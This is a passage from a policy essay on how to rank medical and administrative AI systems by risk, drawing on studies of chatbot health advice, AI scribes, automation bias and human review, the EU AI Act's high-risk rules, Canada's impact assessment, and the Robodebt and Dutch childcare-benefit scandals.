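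Missing content was again the bigger problem, accounting for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. The overviews did much better on emergencies. They directed people to care with suitable urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions, and failed to do so for about 21.

The citations were a poor guide to quality. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them, and overviews with no sources scored about as well as the rest. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), so readers more often had no sources to check when an error could do more harm.

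Earlier in the year, the Guardian had reported that Google's AI Overviews advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods (Euronews, *Google removes some health-related questions from its AI Overviews following accuracy concerns*, 2026). Experts told the newspaper that this could increase patients' risk of dying. The overviews also gave "normal" ranges for liver tests without allowing for age or sex. Google then reportedly removed the overviews for two questions about liver tests, but searches such as "lft reference range" still produced them.

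### Clinicians who bring their own tools

Clinicians also use products that their hospital has not supplied or checked. For *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) surveyed staff and medical students at a university medical centre in Arizona in May and June 2026. The centre supplied one AI tool, for clinical documentation. Of 44 respondents, 43 had used another AI tool for work in the previous six months. More than 60% used AI to write messages and to draft letters or reports, and some used it to help with diagnosis.

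The survey is almost no help in estimating how common this is. Of the about 2,000 people who could have answered, 43 reported using such tools, which establishes only a minimum of about 2%, and people who like AI may have been more likely to reply. Not all of the use involved general-purpose models. Respondents were as likely to report using chatbots such as ChatGPT as decision-support and diagnostic products, which included specialist tools such as OpenEvidence.

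Unlike a regulator of consumer products, a hospital can still set rules for tasks instead of tools. The intensive care framework from Devanand and colleagues already assigns tiers to uses, so its restrictions on drug dosing would apply to a chatbot on a doctor's own phone. Enforcing those restrictions is harder, because the hospital has no log of what the doctor asked.

### How uses outgrow a purpose

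In these cases the user supplies the medical purpose. A product can also acquire one as its maker adds features. At an MHRA workshop on this subject on 5 February 2026, delegates from industry, medicine, regulation and patient groups discussed two products built on language models. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and does not set out MHRA policy.

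Numan, a digital healthcare provider, positions its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and wants it to explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought that Nu would come close to falling under medical device law once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They were unsure how to treat small differences in wording, such as between telling users they have low iron and telling them they are anaemic.

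The same advice can become medical in a new setting. Delegates regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice, but felt it could be medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug. The technical function and the text are the same in both cases, so an assessor could not use them to tell the cases apart.

The delegates also distinguished "You may have this disease", which they did not see as medical advice, from "You have this disease", which they did. This distinction is weak because a worried user may do the same thing after reading either sentence. The MHRA also notes that for lay users an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as "direct diagnosis". A manufacturer could add "may" to every sentence without making the product safer.

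The other product was TORTUS, the scribe that Oxford University Hospitals later reported on. Its maker has to work out when documentation becomes decision support. Under MHRA's July guidance, that depends partly on whether the software recommends anything new. Delegates warned that TORTUS's errors could become more severe as it connects more deeply to patient records, even if it still only writes notes.

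The delegates concluded that a product's actual functionality and risks should decide whether it is a device, and that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough. By functionality they meant what the product does for a patient, such as giving a diagnosis, so their conclusion does not support functional tiers. They asked regulators to classify products by the risk that the model's outputs pose to health, and not to focus only on how the model works.

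They suggested several ways to handle products that fall just outside the definition of a medical device. Makers could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why a product is not a device and how they stop it from becoming one. A light-touch scheme could make all products used in healthcare visible to a regulator without imposing the full duties of device makers. Companies could also search customer reviews for signs of unintended use. For example, a customer who writes "it found my thyroid problem" is describing a use that may not be in the brochure.

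### A recipe and a dose in the same tier

A functional tier would cover ChatGPT as a generative system even without a declared purpose. It would also cover AI Overviews, which look like search results but consist of newly written text. DeVerna and colleagues describe a preliminary ruling from May 2026 in which a Munich court reasoned similarly. The case concerned false claims about publishers. Because the overviews evaluated, combined and rewrote existing material, the court treated them as Google's own statements and denied them the legal protection of ordinary search results.

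A chatbot generates a recipe for lentil soup the same way it generates an insulin dose, so tiering by novelty would put both in the top tier. If that tier required a clinician to approve each answer, recipe requests would be impractical to serve. If its requirements were light enough for recipes, they would do little to prevent an overdose.

A functional tier would also underrate the risk of copied text. After Google removed the two overviews about liver tests, searches for the same questions returned featured snippets, which are passages taken directly from a web page. The snippets still listed healthy ranges, with numbers from a hospital chain in New Delhi. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) checked the results of 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in 11% of the overviews and 7% of the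 snippets. A novelty ranking would put the snippets in a lower tier even though they were slightly less likely to carry a safeguard.

An alternative is to tier each question instead of the whole product. DeVerna and colleagues object that platforms now handle a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours, and they want health questions treated as a separate, higher-stakes category. The rules would cover a chatbot because it is generative, and the safeguards would depend on the consequence of each question.

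The platform would then have to recognise the dangerous questions. Google's removals missed "lft reference range", but that gap is easy to fix. The case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide is harder, because a question about replacing table salt could come from someone planning dinner, and even a recipe can be a health decision for a person with kidney disease.

### Should device law cover general-purpose models?

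The workshop delegates strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. One objection is that many people would lose access to information. Chatbots can explain a diagnosis in plain language at any hour, and DeVerna and colleagues, who favour much more oversight, accept that chatbots may be the only affordable source of medical advice for some people.

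Evidence also suggests that well-designed tools help patients with tasks other than diagnosis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which invited 5,960 US adults to take part, compared two structured assistants with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. People who used the structured assistants were more likely than chatbot users to feel prepared for their appointment and confident about what to ask. The study had no group without AI and measured feelings instead of health, but a ban covering all medical advice could remove such tools too.

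Supporters of regulation can reply that access is valuable only if the advice helps. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who relied on their usual sources did at least as well as chatbot users, so the chatbot users would have lost little without the chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues note that chatbots are less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English, so the people with the fewest alternatives may also get the worst answers.

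A second objection is that general-purpose models are harder to validate. The maker of a stroke program can test it on brain scans from the patients it is meant for, but nobody can list every health question that people might ask a general-purpose model, let alone every way of phrasing it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that even a single asthma case can yield opposite verdicts depending on the format of the answer.

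However, a regulator could require tests of the most dangerous situations without validating every use. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest premarket safety evaluation like that for medical devices and, at a minimum, independent evidence that a consumer health tool handles emergencies safely. If a tool missed none of about 300 varied and representative emergencies, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them. That many tests would be manageable, though they should include real users and the company would have to repeat them after major updates. Current models would need to improve. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage rates in high-risk respiratory cases ranging from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

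The strongest reason not to extend existing device law is that it would repeat the mistake of the functional tier. IMDRF's categories follow the most serious declared use. If regulators treated every foreseeable question as a declared use, a general-purpose model would belong in or near the top category because someone will ask it about a stroke, and that category would also cover its answers about lentil soup.

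Regulators could avoid this by assessing a separate health feature, such as ChatGPT Health, as its own product. The MHRA does not accept disclaimers that a company's marketing contradicts, so one can already argue that some of these features have a medical purpose. But if only labelled health features faced device rules, a company could drop the label and let people ask the ordinary chatbot. The delegates also noticed that strong restrictions on regulated tools can send users to general-purpose models that answer more freely.

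Some duties could apply without a declared purpose. Shankar and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 243, which has required crisis-prevention protocols, disclosures and annual reports for companion chatbots since January 2026. The law covers a type of product whose users may be in danger, whatever the company says the product is for.

DeVerna and colleagues propose broader duties. Platforms would answer health questions only from sources that medical bodies have vetted, and doctors' malpractice liability would extend to chatbots that give medical guidance. Restricting sources may help less than intended, because Agnoli and colleagues found no link between an overview's accuracy and how well the cited pages supported it. Liability could give companies a reason to improve their answers, but a patient would need to prove what the chatbot had written.

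For that reason, their proposals on records seem the most useful place to start. Companies would give users access to their own health conversations, report harmful exchanges as drug makers report side effects, and let independent researchers study the systems in use. None of this requires a regulator to decide in advance whether a question about salt is medical. With such access, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning might have been able to read the answer he received.

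## Does human review justify a lower tier?

The man who poisoned himself with bromide had no professional to check the chatbot's answer. In a hospital somebody usually does check, and both ways of ranking AI systems treat that as a reason for a lower tier. A functional ranking does so because a reviewer can compare a transcript with the recording, and a ranking by consequence does so because a clinician still makes the decision when software only informs it. Devanand and colleagues describe errors in their lowest tier as "readily detected and reversible", and they want clinicians to treat middle-tier output like advice from a junior colleague.

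Whether human review justifies a lower tier depends on how many harmful errors it catches. Reviewers who stop half of them halve the expected harm. If each tier represents ten times the expected harm of the tier below it, reviewers would have to stop 90% of harmful errors to justify moving a tool down one tier.

### Edits to notes and messages

Human review can reduce errors by close to 90% in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%.

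Reviewers do much worse at finding what a summary has left out. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, in which unaided reviewers detected 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries even though they had the source document. Detection also varies between reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words that they could spot from the text alone. The best reader caught 92% and the worst 42%. A rule that gives a tool credit because "a clinician reviews the output" does not account for this difference.

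Studies of clinicians at work rarely give a detection rate. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), they reported accidental omissions in 18% of those 356 notes. The physicians were judging their own notes, so the 18% reflects only the omissions they noticed and doesn't measure how many they missed.

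Data on patient messages also don't show whether reviewers catch errors. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it. So clinicians don't simply approve every draft. But an edit may soften the tone or shorten a paragraph and leave a wrong dose in place, and a clinician may ignore a draft because the message needed no reply. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

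Careful editing also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. After an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing their own. A doctor who is running late can edit carefully and lose the time saved, or skim the draft. Skimming presumably lets more errors through, but these figures can't show how many more.

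### Accepting a wrong suggestion

A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer is no longer an independent check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

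| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used a simulated product, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong 30% of the time, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a clinic. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time.

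Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was lower with incorrect AI recommendations than with no AI. A ranking by consequence puts software that "only informs" in a lower tier on the assumption that the clinician would decide just as well without it. This result suggests that the software can worsen the clinician's own judgement.

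The same paper reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. That supports the functional argument for ranking outputs by how easily someone can check them. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is a problem for the American exemption for decision support whose basis doctors can review, because the reasoning may persuade doctors even when the recommendation is wrong.

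Inexperienced staff have the most to gain from AI advice but may be the least able to reject it when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit.

A randomised trial in cardiology gives a more encouraging result. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a language model system, though this figure depends on what they noticed. The cardiologists identified most hallucinations, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

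The kind of error may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In one case, AMIE hallucinated a feature that the heart scan report did not mention, which a cardiologist could discover by reading the report. The radiologists had no such document to check, so they had to look at the mammogram again and trust their own reading over the suggestion.

### When automation fails

Research outside medicine suggests where a boundary between tiers might go. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They treated automation as higher if it did more of the work or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation at these stages might sound an alarm for abnormal symptoms, make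 a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver it through a pump.

The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau to measure how the degree of automation relates to performance. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one ranking rises or falls with another. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for selecting an action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The meta-analysis suggests that people who still choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation and recover better when the system fails.

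The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not report performance after a breakdown. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. A newer simulation of air traffic control supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that when automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people resolved it faster if they had been working with the lower degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex workplace, which would include an intensive care unit.

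If the result holds in hospitals, a clinician's approval should count for less once a tool starts choosing what to do. A program that arranges a patient's blood results could stay in a lower tier than one that names a drug, even if a doctor approves both. The two principles agree on this boundary, which roughly matches the step from informing to driving a decision in IMDRF's table and the step from summarising to proposing a treatment on the functional ladder.

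Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis counts diagnosis as analysis, which would put it in the safer category, whereas IMDRF puts software that diagnoses in its highest level of significance. The mammogram experiment supports IMDRF's classification, because the radiologists received only a rating and no instruction to act, yet still made errors by following it.

A breakdown is also easier to notice than most AI errors. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot knows something has gone wrong. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's warfarin out of a note, the note still looks complete, so nothing prompts the doctor to step in.

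### Looking for what is missing

A reviewer can check an invented symptom by searching for the source of the sentence that reports it. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to know, remember or work out what the note should contain, then notice that it isn't there.

AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested them on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single error, and measured how often a checker gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of a checker scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. Another checker, which the researchers' own company uses in production, had been told that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but explicitly asking the checker to look for important omissions had some effect.

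Breaking the search for gaps into smaller questions helped more. The system first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version detected 36.9% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging 6.2% of complete notes. That is better than guessing, but it would still miss most of the flawed notes. Both versions struggled when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere, such as when a note omitted an examination finding and still cited it in the diagnosis.

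It is not settled whether people find omissions harder to detect than additions to the same degree, but prompts help them too. When Bedi and colleagues marked source sentences that a summary had probably left out, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3%. With the flags' help, coverage reached 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. This is still below the 90% needed in the tenfold example.

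### Who was in the room

A clinician who took part in a consultation can also check the note against their own memory. Two of the three commercial scribes in *One note in three* wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section that described the patient's rash.

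The clinician who made that call can tell at once that the examination never happened. A colleague who reads the note a month later may assume a doctor saw what it describes and use the description to judge whether the rash has spread. The first review is therefore a much better chance to catch the error. But memory has limits, and a doctor who paid no attention when a patient mentioned her father's sudden death will not notice that the note leaves it out.

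Someone who reviews a summary of an old record may not have witnessed any of the events in it, so the only full check is to read the record. To keep the expected share of unflagged omissions below 15%, Bedi and colleagues' system had to show reviewers about 15 of the 52 sentences in an average consultation. For discharge summaries drawn from several notes, it had to show them 236 of 359, so reviewers avoided only a third of the reading. A better summariser than the one they used, Llama 3.3, might leave less to check.

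Ranking tools by function would put an AI scribe and a record summariser in the same tier because both summarise, on the assumption that human review protects patients equally well with either tool. A hospital could reasonably give review more weight for a scribe when the doctor from the consultation checks the note the same day, and very little weight for a record summariser.

### Oversight on paper

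Many policies promise "human oversight" without saying who will review what. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* calls this an "epistemic placebo" if the promise creates a documented appearance of oversight but lacks any one of four things:

- a designated reviewer who knows the field;
- a defined process with points at which the reviewer decides;
- enforceable consequences for skipping it;
- a record of reviews and their outcomes that an auditor can inspect.

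A hospital with gaps in its oversight does not count as having a placebo if it has documented them and set a deadline for closing them. The essay argues that a placebo is worse than an obvious gap, because managers who believe they already have oversight see less reason to pay for it. Britain's rule for scribes carries this risk because it relies on clinicians to review summaries, and a clinician can click "approve" without reading the summary.

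The four elements don't guarantee that anyone catches errors, either. A hospital could name a consultant, write a procedure, discipline people who ignore it and keep perfect logs showing that every note had passed, while its reviewers still missed half the omissions.

The better reply to the charge that review is a placebo is to measure what reviewers catch. The speech-recognition and cardiology results show that people can remove most errors of some kinds, and *CARE* shows, with its flags, that changing the process can raise the share they catch. A hospital could plant known errors in drafts of simulated consultations and have its own staff review them in the usual way. If the staff caught 29 out of 29 representative errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like those. It should test omissions and additions separately, since reviewers who are good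 at catching one may not be good at catching the other.

It would also have to tell reviewers what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, an AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under a more lenient one, with the same model and evidence. Human reviewers who disagree about whether a missing family history matters could produce very different results from the same notes.

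Any credit should apply only to the tool, staff and working conditions tested. Catching all 29 errors in a quiet training room is little evidence that the same team would catch them at four in the morning with six patients waiting. The hospital should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

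## Benefits, courts and other decisions outside medicine

A hospital can test its reviewers and lower a tool's tier if they catch enough errors. The European Union's AI Act, which covers many decisions outside medicine, is less flexible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a developer cannot take a system out of the Act's high-risk group just by requiring a person to check its output.

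Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on the area in which it is used. The Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it names particular uses, such as evaluating who qualifies for public benefits. AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices, is classed as high-risk under a separate rule.

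This list groups systems by consequence, but coarsely. Legislators chose uses in which mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and did not divide those uses into levels. A tool that ranks families for social housing and one that drafts a judgment about a small unpaid bill are both classed as high-risk.

### A functional test inside the AI Act

Some systems with a listed use can still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, exempts a system that does at least one of the following:

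- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

These conditions mostly describe what a system does, so they put a functional test inside a scheme based on consequence. European device law applies the two principles in the opposite order. Under the Commission's draft on the AI Act, a system needs to meet only one condition, and nobody separately assesses whether it could still do harm. The developer decides whether the system meets a condition, but must document that decision and register the system.

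No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or reliability. Predicting which applicants will commit fraud is profiling, but sorting them by age is not necessarily profiling.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and the target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026).

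The draft's examples show how much depends on function.

| Tool | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Tells a benefits officer an applicant's age | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports for an officer deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt |
| Answers an officer's legal questions about a particular applicant | High-risk |
| Flags benefit applications for possible fraud | High-risk |

The exemption for summaries is hard to defend. If a summary of a medical report leaves out that the applicant cannot climb stairs, the officer may refuse home care the applicant needs. The Commission relies on the officer to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, but an officer with time to read all the reports would have little use for a summary.

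The draft is also inconsistent about selection. It suggests that labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is more than a narrow procedural task, but a summariser makes a similar distinction when it keeps some sentences and drops others. The Commission has a better case for another exemption, for software that summarises a conversation between an officer and an applicant, because the officer was present and can check the summary, as a doctor checks a scribe's note.

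### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government scores each system instead of looking it up in a list of uses. Its rules apply to any "system, tool or statistical model" that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, so even a simple formula can be covered. Departments answer a weighted questionnaire, and the total score places the project in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards.

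The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers a decision's effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long they last and whether they are reversible. An older version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also covers what the system can do, such as recognise images, and whether it automates a decision fully or partly, so the score combines function with consequence.

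Duration and reversibility are useful because they apply in any field. A late payment and a late licence are different harms, for example, but both delays can be measured in days. As in the psychotherapy protocol, adding up points can let low scores offset an alarming one. Reversibility can also be misleading. A wrongful debt may look reversible because an agency can always refund the money in principle, but the debtor may have gone without food before the refund arrives.

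### Robodebt

Australia's government ran the automated debt scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.
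2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported.
4. If the person could not provide it, the department demanded repayment of benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual total is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having hidden A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 altogether. People with irregular work were therefore the most likely to receive false debts, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

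The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100. The judgment refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a claimed debt.

The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that it was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

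The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 while it was running and concluded that it complied with law and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another official had misled a government department in 2015 while the proposal was taking shape. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

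### The Dutch childcare-benefit scores

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded that people without it received higher risk scores (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The tax authority acknowledged that low incomes had also raised the score since at least March 2016 (NL Times, *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, 2021).

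The model served as a first filter and did not itself refuse anyone's benefit. Officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. An account in the AI Incident Database describes how they hastily marked claims by some parents with dual citizenship as fraudulent.

The people harmed are harder to count here than in the Australian case. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, but not every applicant was a victim, and the scandal involved more than the model. Parents whom the government recognised as victims received at least €30,000.

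IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million and called its use of data on dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. The government resigned over the scandal.

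### Where the schemes would have placed them

| Scheme | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Output novelty | Low | Low or middle |
| Decision consequence | High | High, unless the official's review earns it a lower tier |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, if it counts as AI | High-risk |
| Canada's assessment | Covered, at a level that depends on the answers | Covered, at a level that depends on the answers |

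Robodebt ranks low on novelty because it only averaged stored figures, and the American billing codes and the European device guidance treat averaging as presenting data. A defender of functional tiers could correctly object that "you earned A$500 in this fortnight" was a new claim that appeared nowhere in the tax records. But an assessor could not tell this from the arithmetic alone, since the same average would be harmless in a report on household incomes. The assessor would have to look at the decision, in which the department used the average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

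The Dutch model is harder to place on the functional ladder because it neither retrieved nor wrote text. It reduced an application to a score, which adds very little content. But the score was an inference about the applicant, so the model would fall in the middle of a scheme like the American billing codes.

Reclaiming benefits is a listed use under the AI Act, and Robodebt went beyond preparation because it judged each person's income. But the Act covers only AI, and BTW Media (2026) notes that the record on Robodebt concerns rules, data matching and administration instead. The Act might therefore not have applied to the scheme at all, much as device law does not apply to the allergy tool. Canada's wider definition avoids this gap.

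The Dutch model closely resembles the Commission's example of a tool that flags applications for possible fraud. The draft classifies that tool as high-risk even though a person investigates every flag, because a flag alone can delay or suspend a payment. The profiling rule would probably block an exemption too. It is sensible to limit how much human review counts here, because an official who receives a file marked as suspicious is open to automation bias from the start.

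The two cases show that a system can add very little and still do grave harm. They don't show how often this happens, since both are well known only because they went so badly. A high tier would not have been enough by itself. Robodebt's software could have passed a test of whether it calculated averages correctly, because the fault lay in using those averages as evidence of debt. An expert could have found that flaw by reading the rules, without testing any cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

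The department made claims of about A$4,100 against hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had little money to spare. That scale also made the consequences more serious than those of a single claim, which might seem only moderate.

### Courts and invented citations

In court, as in a hospital, a professional usually makes the decision. The AI Act's list covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Commission's draft excludes keyword search but includes tools that analyse the facts of a case and suggest how precedents apply. This distinction is close to the one between retrieving and generating.

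Transcribing hearings is also not classed as high-risk. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but treats the tool's purpose as purely technical. If the software invents a sentence during a pause, as Whisper sometimes did, it could enter the record as testimony. A summary of the key arguments might be high-risk, although a transcript that omits the word "not" from a witness's answer could matter more than a clumsy summary.

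Lawyers' own research tools are excluded for a different reason: lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. Yet language models are known to invent cases. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. The fine put responsibility on the lawyers who signed the brief, much as Britain's rule for scribes leaves doctors responsible for their notes.

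Ranking by function works better here than ranking by area of use, because a plain database cannot invent a case. A functional scheme would require someone to check the citations of any tool that writes its own answers, whoever used it. A lawyer can look up a case by name in a minute, but checking whether the tool has described a real case correctly takes much longer, because the lawyer has to read the judgment. The Commission's draft would nevertheless exempt a public case-law database that summarises decisions and search results, even when judges use it.

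### Harms without a common scale

IMDRF's table works because doctors broadly agree that death is worse than lasting disability, and that both are worse than a minor illness. No similar ranking exists for a refused visa, a lost school place and a wrongful debt. The AI Act handles this by listing uses instead of grading harms, which creates odd boundaries. For example, the Commission's draft treats family benefits as essential but excludes tax remission even when it supports people financially, although losing €200 a month from either would reduce a family's budget by the same amount.

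Compensation payments do not give assessors a scale for scoring a wrongful debt in advance either. The 2026 Australian settlement sets aside A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder's A$35 million, that is about A$3,500 each on average. Recognised Dutch parents received an average of €40,400. The two groups suffered different losses, and Australia had separately promised refunds, so the gap does not measure how much each country valued the harm.

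Medicine's assumption about who checks the output is also unsafe in other fields. A doctor owes a duty to the patient and can often examine them again, whereas a benefits officer works for the agency seeking repayment. Under Robodebt, much of the checking fell to the people accused of owing money, who had to find evidence of income going back as far as 2010–11. Whoever assigns a tier to such a system should assume that many errors will get through, because the people best placed to notice them may have lost their payslips or be unable to challenge a government department.

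Agencies could still consider time, as medicine does. A benefits agency can measure how many days pass between a wrong decision and the first lost payment, how long an appeal takes, and how many people miss the appeal deadline. If payments stop after two weeks and appeals take six months, a decision that looks reversible on a questionnaire can leave someone without income for more than five months.
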